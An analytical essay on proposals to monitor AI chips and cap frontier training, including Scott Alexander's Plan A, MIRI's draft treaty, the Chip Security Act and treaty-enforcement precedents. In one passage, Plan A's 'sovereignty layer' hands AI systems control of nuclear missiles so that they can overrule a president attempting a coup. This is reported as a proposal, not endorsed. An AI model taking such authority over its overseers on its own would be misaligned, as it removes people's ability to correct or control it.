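Alexander compares chip monitoring to how the United States regulates potentially addictive drugs such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and pharmacies enter every sale in a database that any doctor in the state can consult. The system is a great nuisance, with extra forms for doctors, missed prescriptions for patients, and shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and Alexander doesn't think the system has turned life into a "global panopticon". He expects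 chip rules to be easier to enforce, because there are fewer chip factories and bigger companies own them.

He guesses that the AI chip industry, which now faces about an average amount of regulation, would become more heavily regulated than 95 per cent of American industries. His own first guess was 75 per cent. A chip expert he consulted estimated 95, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable gave 97.

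The comparison with medicine is less reassuring for end users, because the medicine database records patients. A chip register that copied this feature would list everyone who used a monitored chip, including anyone with a chatbot account. Alexander's version of the register stops at the data centre. The 1970 law that regulates Xanax also covers cocaine, and Alexander blames the cocaine ban for no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. So the same law produced dull paperwork for factories and harsh policing of a drug trade that anyone could join with a packet small enough to hide. Chips resemble the factory case as long as few companies make them and each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars.

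Alexander argues that phones and laptops are safe from monitoring. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so nobody owns one by accident. People could in theory link ordinary devices to train AI, but these devices exchange data slowly and have little memory. The largest successful training run on scattered machines was about 0.1 per cent of the size of a frontier run, and even that used AI chips. According to Alexander, Plan A estimates that one frontier run would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, or hundreds of millions of devices. No government could secretly commandeer so many.

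Plan A does have a clause for consumer devices. If their production seemed likely to reach about twice the present level, governments might limit it through tradable permits, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander says buyers would pay a tax but would not need a licence. He calculates that at current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s even without an AI boom. Plan A runs until 2040, so the clause would probably take effect.

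He concedes that the plan would reduce freedom by regulating the chip industry more heavily, temporarily taxing consumer hardware, and banning the training of new open-weight models. He argues that the ban would involve no surveillance, because officials would only have to stop a few large companies from training such models and would not search anyone's computer. He also doubts that companies will still give models away once training one costs $10 billion. But he worries that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban without the requirement that companies publish their algorithms, which is meant to spread power.

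Alexander's last argument is that Americans already accept more intrusive monitoring than Plan A's chip rules. Banks have records of who sold a customer a $9.99 sandwich. Months before a user killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI staff debated whether to report the user's violent messages to the police, and the company decided not to. Alexander says Plan A's rule against keeping records of conversations would end such monitoring, but according to the critical essay, the full guarantee would cover only about a millionth of computing power.

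### Home servers and gaming cards

Some of Alexander's readers at Astral Codex Ten worried less about laptops than about other machines. One had built a home computer in 2016 from old server parts, which become cheap as newer ones replace them, and feared that the government would want to register such machines. Redesigned consumer chips frightened this reader most, because they would control what people could do with their own computers. The reader would accept the rules only for hardware too powerful to run at home, suggested testing this by whether it could run on an ordinary 120-volt socket, and wanted the limit to rise as technology improved.

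An American household socket supplies at most about 1,800 watts, enough for one or two H100 chips, which can draw 700 watts each. MIRI's draft treaty would leave 16 such chips in private hands. Those need about 11 kilowatts, so the limit is currently well above what a person could run from one socket. That could change if the treaty's technical body lowered the limit, or if somebody invented a chip that did the same work with much less power.

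Another objection is that nobody can cleanly separate AI chips from other chips. Both mostly multiply and add, and graphics cards use the same kind of mathematics as AI. One reader predicted that manufacturers would respond to any legal definition by designing the most powerful chip that fell just outside it. That chip would then be the cheapest way to train AI, and officials would have to keep widening the definition until it covered almost every computer.

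Other readers replied that the difference between AI chips and consumer chips is larger than it sounds. AI chips have large circuits dedicated to multiplying big tables of numbers, with a lot of very fast memory beside them. Few other jobs need this, and the same large model runs several orders of magnitude more slowly on consumer hardware, if it fits in the memory at all. Rental prices seem to reflect this. A reader who had looked into renting out a gaming card for AI training found that it would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the electricity cost. The law also draws arbitrary lines in many other areas without creating a police state.

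These replies describe the present market, in which buyers want the best AI chips. Manufacturers have no reason to disguise those chips now, but a ban would give them one. Still, as one of the sceptics conceded, a chip can fall outside the definition and be too slow to matter.

The most libertarian objection came from a reader who considered the war on drugs and the rules that make banks watch their customers two of the worst regulatory developments of the past fifty years. Alexander's reassurance that chip rules would resemble them made this reader more worried. The reader runs AI models at home to avoid surveillance, and argued that free software also helps people who never use it, because big companies have to offer something better.

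### What better algorithms do to the threshold

The critics' best technical argument is that any limit on computing power goes out of date. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *g* every year, a training run that needs 10^26 FLOP today, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, will need 10^26 / *g*^*t* FLOP after *t* years. MIRI's draft treaty restricts research because of this problem.

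An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, or about 1.26 × 10^22 a year at 40 per cent use. One chip would therefore take about 8,000 years to complete the original run. After five years of better algorithms, it would need far less time.

| Yearly improvement (*g*) | FLOP needed after five years | Time for one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 5 × 10^24 | about 420 years |
| 3 | 4 × 10^23 | about 33 years |
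| 5.3 | 2.4 × 10^22 | about 2 years |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10^22 | about 1 year |

The range from 1.8 to 5.3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, most of them at the research group Epoch AI. They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes *g* a little under 3. Their 95 per cent confidence interval, five to fourteen months, gives the range. A value of 6 is just above it, but the study measured how well models predict text and did not count later techniques, such as training models to reason at length, so the true figure could be higher.

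At *g* = 3, the owner of 16 H100s could finish the run in about two years, and at *g* = 6 in less than a month. Alexander says the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30 per cent a year, so the performance of a $40,000 H100 would cost about $6,700 after five years, which a keen hobbyist could afford. Officials who still wanted to prevent such a run would then have to monitor private homes.

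The calculation leaves out memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, far too little for one chip to train the largest models. The calculation also assumes that whoever does the training has the data and the newest algorithms.

One reply is that the best models will improve too. If by 2031 a hobbyist can train a model as good as today's best, the leading companies will have something far better, and may have used it to secure computers against attack and to develop vaccines. One of Alexander's readers expected that Anthropic's Mythos would by then be "just a fun toy". This reply works for dangers that better AI can defend against. But a cap on computing power deliberately holds back the best models, so home-made ones would catch up faster. Plan A would keep some of this protection because it lets the best models improve slowly, while MIRI's halt would lose most of it.

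The other reply is that improvements found at large scale may not help small runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested important innovations from 2012 to 2023 on small models. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency, while Ho and colleagues' estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain over those years. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, so someone training on a few chips would gain much less than the table suggests.

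This second reply is strong evidence against the fastest rows of the table, though it cannot rule out a future discovery that favours small runs. The threshold will probably fall more slowly than the critics calculate, but few people on either side expect it to stay where it is. The conflict between monitoring chips and leaving homes alone may arise in ten or twenty years instead of five, and by then, according to the ratchet argument, the monitoring agencies will have become normal.

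### The controls that Washington already has

Alexander thought the best evidence of double standards was the Trump administration's January 2026 rules for selling certain AI chips to China. By his account, chipmakers must check their customers' identities as a bank would, and show that those customers do the same with their own customers. They must certify that customers have promised not to disclose the weights of models trained on the chips without informing the American government, and certify how well their customers' customers guard the chips. They must also send all the chips to an outside laboratory, which confirms that they are no more powerful than reported.

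Alexander does not remember hearing about these rules when they came out, and as far as he knows, nobody who called Plan A a threat to freedom commented on them. The rules overlap with Plan A, including in their checks on resale and physical security, but they apply to exports to a rival power, while Plan A would regulate data centres in Virginia and Texas. An American libertarian can consistently accept the export rules and object to Plan A. The trade has since dwindled. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia said it had stopped selling the H200, the most advanced chip it may license to China.

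#### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location tracking. Tom Cotton, a Republican senator, and a bipartisan House group led by Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would make companies check the location of advanced AI chips they send abroad and tell the government if they suspect chips have reached prohibited users. Companies could use inspections, customers' written statements or signals from the chips.

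The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that it would cost the government $12 million through 2031, which suggests a fairly small bureaucracy. By early December the leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, and Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose approval they needed, had agreed too. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, Eastland reports. As of 11 November the administration had commented on the chip measures but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

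The draft that CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* analysed excluded consumer hardware and "edge devices", such as phones and cameras that run AI on the device itself. It did not require a kill switch, and it prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process. It postponed more invasive measures, such as slowing chips down remotely, until after a feasibility study.

Foster already wants to go further. He plans to introduce a bill next year that would require a licence to operate advanced processors and make each chip verify its licence before going online, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). This fits the ratchet argument, since the proposal to control chips arrived before the law to locate them had passed. But a new agency did not change Foster's mind. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*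 reported in 2025 that he wanted both tracking and a way to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Congress has so far agreed only to the tracking.

#### Nvidia's campaign

Nvidia, which would have to build kill switches into its chips, has been their loudest American opponent. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company over the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator claimed that American experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's chips could report their location and be shut down remotely.

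Nvidia answered that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reported. The company argued that a secret way into a chip is a weakness that hackers will find. This is a good engineering argument against a remote halt, especially for data centres that run hospitals or power grids. It is weaker against a location check, in which the chip only responds to a query and nobody gains control of it. Nvidia also had a commercial motive, because foreign customers might avoid chips that Washington could switch off.

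The industry also fought tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's staff had apparently been more confident in private. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says they responded "yeah, of course we can do this" when he discussed the technical details with them, though they put nothing in writing. The trade associations had also wanted proof that the technology worked on a global scale before Congress required it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, called this a Catch-22.

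In December 2025 Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described Nvidia's location software as an optional update that customers could install. On 30 November 2026, with Congress investigating whether smugglers had diverted its chips to China, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* notes that the software cannot turn the chips off.

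A voluntary tool therefore became compulsory for some customers within a year, without a law or a treaty. Two sources told Reuters that Google's parent, Alphabet, already used a similar system to protect its own AI chips from theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

### Why few people called this tyranny

Supporters of the Chip Security Act present it as a way to beat China. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, cited an "AI arms race with the Chinese Communist Party" in endorsing the bill. Dorsey writes that if people can track a pizza to their door, the government can track one of the most valuable technologies on earth. Her employer at the time, the Heritage Foundation, is not known for supporting world government. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, says that any chip leaving the United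 States should carry a tag showing where it goes.

The monitoring falls mostly on foreign companies, and the authority is American. Sovereigntists have nothing to complain about, because the law takes no power away from Washington. Most libertarians care more about searches of Americans than about which chips are in a Malaysian data centre. Many people also never heard of the rules, which is Alexander's explanation. Plan A was presented as a story about superintelligence that included a deal between Trump's successors and Beijing, while the January rules were presented as export regulations.

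Tracking could even lead to looser export controls, because a government that knows where chips are has less reason to ban their sale. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee suggests that better chip security could allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to friendly countries.

These reasons explain the silence, but they do not show that the same tools would be harmless at home. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay in The Cairo Review, traces interest in controlling computing power to people who wanted to prevent the misuse of advanced AI in general, and describes how it narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. The essay criticises the controls for damaging trade and diplomacy, and does not discuss individuals. But if officials could redirect a tool from one target to another within two years, they could redirect it again. Software that locates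 a chip in Kuala Lumpur works equally well in Ohio, and to cover domestic chips Congress would only have to delete the words that limit the law to exports.

### Safeguards

The researchers who developed these ideas anticipated some of this concern. Sastry and colleagues propose exempting small-scale computing and adding four other guardrails. Policymakers would research and adopt methods that protect privacy, use controls on computing power only against risks that justify acting before harm occurs, regularly review which technologies the rules cover, and limit both what officials may do and how they make decisions.

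The best privacy protection is to collect very little. A register needs only a chip's identity and owner, a timing check needs only a signature and a clock, and a rule about cluster size needs only a count of chips. Engineers can do all three today. Secure hardware could extend this to training runs, if a chip could report that a run had stayed under a compute limit without revealing the data. The export-control adviser quoted earlier doubted that a private method exists for checking anything that depends on what users are doing with the chips.

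By these standards the Chip Security Act does fairly well. The draft left out consumer devices, covered a chip's location but not what it computes, and included due process and a study before any stronger measures are added. Fleet Intelligence does a little worse because it gathers operating data that a location check doesn't need. Plan A's register and inspections meet the standards, but its devices on data-centre cables fail them for most users, and its clause on consumer chips conflicts with the exemption for small-scale computing.

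Regular review is the hardest guardrail to apply. Officials who review the limits in the 2030s will find that chips once confined to data centres have become cheap enough for homes, which is a good reason to raise the threshold and leave the owners alone, but also that a dangerous run takes less computing power than it used to, which is a reason to lower it. A review can force officials to choose in public, but the rules written so far do not specify how they should choose.

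## Does an AI treaty need a world authority?

A worldwide limit on AI would need someone to decide who had broken it and make them stop. Thiel and many other critics assume that only a world government, or something close to one, could do that. Governments have limited nuclear and chemical weapons across borders for decades without one, so their record is a good test of that assumption.

### How weapons treaties manage

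The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of the drafters of MIRI's agreement described the treaty as a bargain in which the states that had nuclear weapons kept them, and the others agreed not to build any but could use nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the states without nuclear weapons keep to the agreement.

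The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, bans all chemical weapons for its members. Its inspectors visit private chemical plants as well as military sites. The United States and Russia created no agency for their missile treaties and sent their own officers to inspect each other's bases.

| Agreement | Who inspects | Who decides on a breach | Who punishes | How a state leaves |
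|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | IAEA inspectors, mostly in states without nuclear weapons | The agency's 35-country board, by vote | The Security Council, unless a permanent member vetoes | Three months' notice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors from its own organisation in The Hague | The members, through a 41-country council and a yearly conference | The members; in grave cases the Security Council | 90 days' notice |
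| US-Russian treaties (INF, New START) | Each side's own officers | Each government for itself | Nobody, though the other side can stop complying | Three or six months' notice |
| MIRI's draft | A joint technical body, plus American and Chinese officials | The United States and China together, though any member may act on its own evidence | Any member, up to military strikes | 12 months' notice, during which it gives up its large chip clusters |
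| Plan A | American and Chinese auditors in each other's data centres | Governments, by bargaining | Washington or Beijing, by destroying the other's computing power and losing its own | By breaking the deal and risking that destruction |

The older regimes have worked up to a point, though none of them can arrest anyone or send soldiers. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. By 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But Syria, which joined in 2013, dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and Russia protected it in the Security Council. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating.

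Whether the nuclear record is good enough depends on how much failure people can accept. India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea have built nuclear weapons since 1970, or about one country every 14 years. (Israel probably built its first a few years earlier, and South Africa later dismantled its own.) If countries escaped an AI treaty at random and at the same rate, the chance that none would escape during a ten-year halt would be e^(−10/14), or about 49 per cent. This estimate is crude, because AI chips are harder to make than a simple bomb, which helps a treaty, but algorithms are much easier to copy than plutonium, which hurts it.

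Scher and colleagues think that one escape would be too many, so their draft goes further than the NPT and has members promise to help, or at least not hinder, efforts to stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Most of the pressure for a stronger authority comes from the belief that a single failure would end everything. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous but doesn't hold that belief could accept a record like the NPT's.

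Of the four countries, only North Korea had joined the NPT before it built a bomb. The treaty mostly kept its members from building bombs, and countries outside it were the harder problem.

### A challenge inspection in Ohio

A sovereigntist might worry about foreign inspectors entering an American factory, and the Chemical Weapons Convention does provide for this. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accused country has no right to refuse, although it is allowed to hide equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

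Congress nevertheless set rules in 1998 for inspections in the United States. If another country accused a chemical plant in Ohio, the U.S. Code's section *Authority to conduct inspections* would bar inspectors from entering until an American office, the United States National Authority, had authorised the visit. The president could object to any individual inspector, for example as a security risk, and no court could review the objection.

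An FBI agent would accompany international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Congress barred staff of the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal workplace safety agency from joining them, presumably so that companies would not fear fines for unrelated violations. U.S. law let inspectors examine equipment and records related to the convention, but not financial data, personnel files, patents or research data unless the convention required it. Inspectors could not send samples to a laboratory abroad.

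Officials would first ask the owner for consent. The owner could refuse even if the plant had a standing agreement about inspections, according to the U.S. Code's section *Facility agreements*. The government would then need a criminal search warrant, which would require showing a judge probable cause. The warrant would have to specify which areas, documents and samples the inspectors could access. Anyone who wilfully blocked an authorised inspection would be breaking the law, but the president could refuse the whole request if he decided it might threaten national security.

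These rules are a good answer to anyone who thinks treaty inspectors can go wherever they like, but they also weaken the treaty. The convention has no national security exception, so a president who used the one in US law would probably put the United States in breach, and other members could claim the same right. If China adopted Congress's rules for its own data centres, American inspectors would learn very little.

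The exemption for research data would matter most. Inspectors at a chemical plant can do most of their work without seeing such data. At an AI company, research data include the training code, which inspectors may need to see to learn what kind of model the company is building. MIRI's draft would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. Until then, foreign officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site, whereas Congress's rules for chemical plants normally exempt employees' cars.

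### What the Constitution lets a treaty do

In 1953 Clarice Covert killed her husband, an American air force sergeant, at a base in England. An agreement with Britain let American military courts try such cases, and one convicted her without a jury. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957) the Supreme Court ruled in her favour. Only four justices, led by Hugo Black, endorsed the rule that the Constitution prevails over treaties, but courts have since treated it as settled.

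*Bond v. United States* (2014) is the case most closely tied to the chemical convention. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, spread toxic chemicals on a friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob after learning that the friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. The friend burned her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that carries out the convention. All nine justices sided with her. Six held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover an ordinary local crime, and the other three would have held the law unconstitutional as applied to her.

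Under *Bond*, courts would hesitate to read a vague law about chip clusters as covering somebody's home computer. The decision would give much less protection against a law that named home computers. The majority also did not overrule *Missouri v. Holland*, so a treaty can still expand Congress's powers.

International bodies have trouble making law directly for Americans. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled on limits for a pesticide, methyl bromide, that members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, had agreed on after ratification. The court held that these later decisions were not law that American judges could enforce, partly because it would be constitutionally doubtful to let an international body make such law. The technical body in MIRI's draft could change the thresholds for training runs in much the same way, so Congress would probably have to approve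 each change before it bound an American company. Opponents could also challenge the clause that would let a Chinese official veto an American company's training run.

Libertarians still have some reason to worry. The Constitution limits treaties about as much as it limits ordinary laws, and Congress can do a great deal by ordinary law. Inspectors usually need a warrant to enter a business without consent, but the Supreme Court has made exceptions for closely regulated trades such as liquor and guns. Those exceptions might eventually extend to AI data centres if Congress regulated them heavily enough. Presidents can also make some international agreements without the Senate's consent, as Barack Obama did with the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which Donald Trump abandoned in 2018.

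### Judging a breach, and leaving

In February 2006 the IAEA's board voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The United States and China could not lose such a vote under MIRI's draft treaty, because either could block any decision of its governing council. The council would also review military strikes afterward, so each country could block a finding against its own strike. The United States would therefore be harder to condemn under the draft than under some treaties it has already joined. Brazil would have no seat on the council at first, so it could not block a finding against itself.

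A country would give up much more by leaving this treaty than by leaving the older ones. It would have a year to hand over or disable every chip cluster above the draft's limit, along with its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal rules they found in earlier agreements. They also describe stricter options they left out, such as kill switches that let each side permanently shut down the other's clusters. On paper, the United States could leave, but only by giving up most of its AI industry, so leaving would not return it to where it was before it signed.

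Plan A's designers worry instead that the deal could fall apart, as other agreements have, Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten. Russia suspended its part in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. So Plan A is meant to finish its work within a decade or two.

A deal that collapses could be worse than no deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a race after a collapse would be much faster and more dangerous. Under Plan A, factories keep making chips while governments restrict how companies use them, so the racers would start with far more hardware. Forethought thinks this hardly matters to someone who already considers extinction 99 per cent likely. For someone who puts it at 10 per cent, and who would otherwise expect a chip shortage to prevent any sudden leap, the deal could make things much worse.

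The best reason to fear that an AI treaty would drift towards a permanent authority is that leaving would become more dangerous the longer the treaty lasted, which would give members good reasons to make leaving harder. Plan A's answer is that each side can destroy the other's computing power. The essayist who asked about a regular Cuban missile crisis doubts that this would work as nuclear deterrence does, because radar can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous training run might be visible only to a panel of experts who disagree with one another.

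Plan A would also end with AI systems that could overrule a president. Alexander explains that around 2040, if people were certain that AI systems were aligned, governments would hand them what he calls the "sovereignty layer". An AI would control the nuclear missiles and refuse to launch them for anyone attempting a coup, while elected leaders continued to make ordinary policy. Voters could not easily reverse this handover. Alexander expects countries or companies to give their AI systems different values and the systems to bargain with one another, so the arrangement need not create a single world authority.

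### Countries that refuse to join

A treaty normally creates no duties for a state that hasn't joined it, but members can still put economic pressure on that state to join. Under the Montreal Protocol, members stopped trading ozone-destroying chemicals with non-members, and every country in the UN has now joined.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that each country regulate its own companies and that an International AI Agency certify the national rules. A country without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The agency would need no soldiers, because a few companies in a few countries make the chips. The import ban would work against Brazil or Nigeria, but not against a country that can make good enough chips itself, as China is trying to do. The paper also suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out the largest training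 runs in one joint project, which would concentrate power in another way.

Writing in Persuasion in June 2026, ControlAI's Andrea Miotti proposes responding to countries outside a treaty with export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services. He does not mention bombing, but MIRI's draft allows military strikes, which Scher and colleagues justify as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Most international lawyers would find this argument strained, since the article covers self-defence against an armed attack and a data centre is not one. A treaty between Washington and Beijing could not change this for a country that never signed it, so any strike there would rest on the two powers' strength rather than on law.

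Sabotage and force both have precedents. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. In June 2025, a day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, and American aircraft joined in nine days later. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency's inspectors, so the strikes may have left the world knowing less about the programme they were meant to stop. Sanctions did not make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

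Two great powers enforcing a treaty on their own judgement would create no new bureaucracy, and as rivals they would have some reason to expose each other's abuses. But a country they suspected would have nobody to appeal to. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded within two weeks. The agency did not stop the war, but its inspectors turned out to be right. For people in most countries, an agency that can withhold chips and has to give its reasons seems less dangerous than two governments that can bomb their country. Americans may see it differently, because one of those governments is their own.

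Both plans also depend on countries that would have little say in them. Alexander describes Plan A's other members as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. The plan would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the rival power could easily destroy them. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that this treats sovereign countries as convenient locations. He adds that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own leverage and would bargain for exemptions and security guarantees.

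Kyle Corbitt, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, doubted that Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in their country. Mowshowitz replied that this was not an especially hard part of the plan as long as the economics worked. He may be right, but the economics would have to be very good to make up for Canada becoming a target.

### Is AI harder to check than warheads?

Critics of the comparison with arms control have a good argument that the use of AI chips is harder to verify than the number of missiles. Under New START, inspectors counted missiles and warheads, and satellites could see the silos. An AI chip looks the same whether it is being used to design drugs or to train a forbidden model. Scher and colleagues concede that owners could probably evade today's remote monitoring, so inspectors would have to stay on site all the time or the chips would have to be turned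 off.

The ban on research would be even harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to watch. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and between a few million and tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a different kind of AI unnoticed. Their draft therefore relies on interviews, spying, and protection and asylum for whistleblowers.

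The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer comparison than New START, since the same chemical can go into a pesticide or a weapon. Its inspectors deal with this partly by focusing on plants that make or use more than a certain amount. A limit on the size of chip clusters works the same way, but better algorithms keep lowering the amount of computing power needed to reach a given capability.

The critics are right that an AI treaty would need more intrusive checks than a missile treaty, but that doesn't mean a world body would have to carry them out. MIRI's draft leaves the spying to national intelligence services, partly because an international body with its own intelligence service would be unprecedented. American police would find undeclared chips in Ohio, and an American agency would keep track of the researchers and impose the penalties. More intrusive checks would mostly give governments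 more power over their own citizens, which libertarians have reason to dislike even without an international agency.

### What a race might produce instead

People who want an agreement answer that power may also concentrate without one. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) argues that AI is moving economic and political power from governments to companies. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant AI models that Stanford University tracked for 2022. Chesterman compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which in the early nineteenth century controlled half of global trade and had its own army, though he grants that they don't have that much economic or military power. He was the principal researcher for the UN's AI advisory body, so he is not neutral on whether the world needs more governance.

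One recent episode counts against him. According to Miotti, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and the company had to disable it. A government that can do that has not lost control of its companies. The race might instead end with one dominant state that the leading companies work for.

Alexander gives a calculation to show how this could happen. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow by a factor of (2.5 / 2)^10, or about nine, in ten years, and America could easily crush China. He uses the example to explain why Plan A restricts growth as well as AI research. No economy has ever sustained growth close to these rates for ten years, and the argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't expect AI to cause such growth.

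The lead in AI is also much smaller. The essayist who criticised Plan A puts America's lead over China in AI models at about eight months, and isn't sure whether it will grow or whether it would be enough for one country to dominate the other. If AI improves gradually and several companies stay close behind the leader, the danger of a race is a weak reason to let Chinese inspectors into Virginia. If a lead of a few months proved decisive, the country that held it could make rules without a treaty for everyone else, who would have no veto or right to leave.

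## An old movement or a new coalition?

The charge that AI safety leads to world government sounds so much like the John Birch Society's old warnings about the UN that people easily mistake the two for one campaign. An argument's origin doesn't determine whether it is right, but it affects what its supporters will do next. Someone who has wanted to leave the UN since the 1960s will not accept a better-drafted AI treaty, while a coalition formed only to oppose one proposal may split when that proposal changes.

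An argument is inherited when the same people, organisations or donors carry it from one subject to the next. When unconnected groups reach similar conclusions from different starting points, their arguments only resemble each other. Shared staff and money are good evidence of inheritance, but a shared phrase is not, because anyone can pick one up.

### Who inherited the anti-UN argument

Some of the people and outlets making this charge clearly come from the older movement against the UN. The New American is the Birch Society's own magazine, and Alex Newman and Tom DeWeese campaigned against the UN before they took up AI.

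Mike Adams got the story second-hand, through a book and a radio show, without any help from the Birch Society. Writing as healthranger, he says he explained his theory of the two AI factions on Alex Jones's programme. Jones, the best-known conspiracy broadcaster in America, has often credited *None Dare Call It Conspiracy*, a 1971 bestseller by the society's spokesman Gary Allen, with shaping his views as a teenager.

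The newsletter tierneyrealnewsnetwork uses the old vocabulary most freely. It claims that the "New World Order" chooses which companies keep their AI models locked, and that nuclear power, satellites, undersea cables and the early internet raised the same question of who has final authority. The cables are a poor example for its case, because governments founded what is now the International Telecommunication Union in 1865 so that telegraph messages could cross borders, and the union's members still govern themselves.

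Money from Charles Koch, a former member of the Birch Society, connects the libertarians to it. His father, the oil refiner Fred Koch, was one of its founders. Charles quit in 1968, partly because the society supported the Vietnam War. He went on to co-found the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and his foundations have given heavily to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, where Adam Thierer worked for more than a decade before he joined R Street. Libertarians of this kind generally want free trade and easier immigration, and the Birch Society has campaigned against both.

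The libertarian case has a closer precedent in the fight over encryption in the 1990s. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have scrambled telephone calls and given the keys to two government agencies. Officials also applied weapons export rules to strong encryption software, and they investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for three years after his program spread abroad. Civil libertarians argued that code is speech and that nobody can outlaw mathematics, and by the end of the decade they had mostly won.

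Marc Andreessen lived through the 1990s fight over encryption as a co-founder of Netscape, which had to sell foreigners a browser with deliberately weak encryption. Nvidia cited the Clipper chip in 2025 when it argued against kill switches. Adams repeats the encryption campaigners' line, perhaps unknowingly, when he writes "You cannot ban math".

The list of "patron saints" at the end of Andreessen's manifesto includes the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises but nobody from the Birch Society. It also includes Bertrand Russell, who argued for a world government after Hiroshima.

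Peter Thiel's one real link to the anti-UN movement is the $2.6 million he gave to a political committee that supported Ron Paul's 2012 presidential campaign. Paul had introduced the bill to take the United States out of the UN, and in 2008 he spoke at the Birch Society's fiftieth-anniversary dinner. But Paul was also the country's leading libertarian politician, which is enough to explain the donation. Thiel takes his idea of a world state from novels, scripture and Carl Schmitt. He also funded the early work of the institute that became MIRI, so judged by his donations alone, he is at least as close to the people who drafted the AI treaty as to those who fought the UN.

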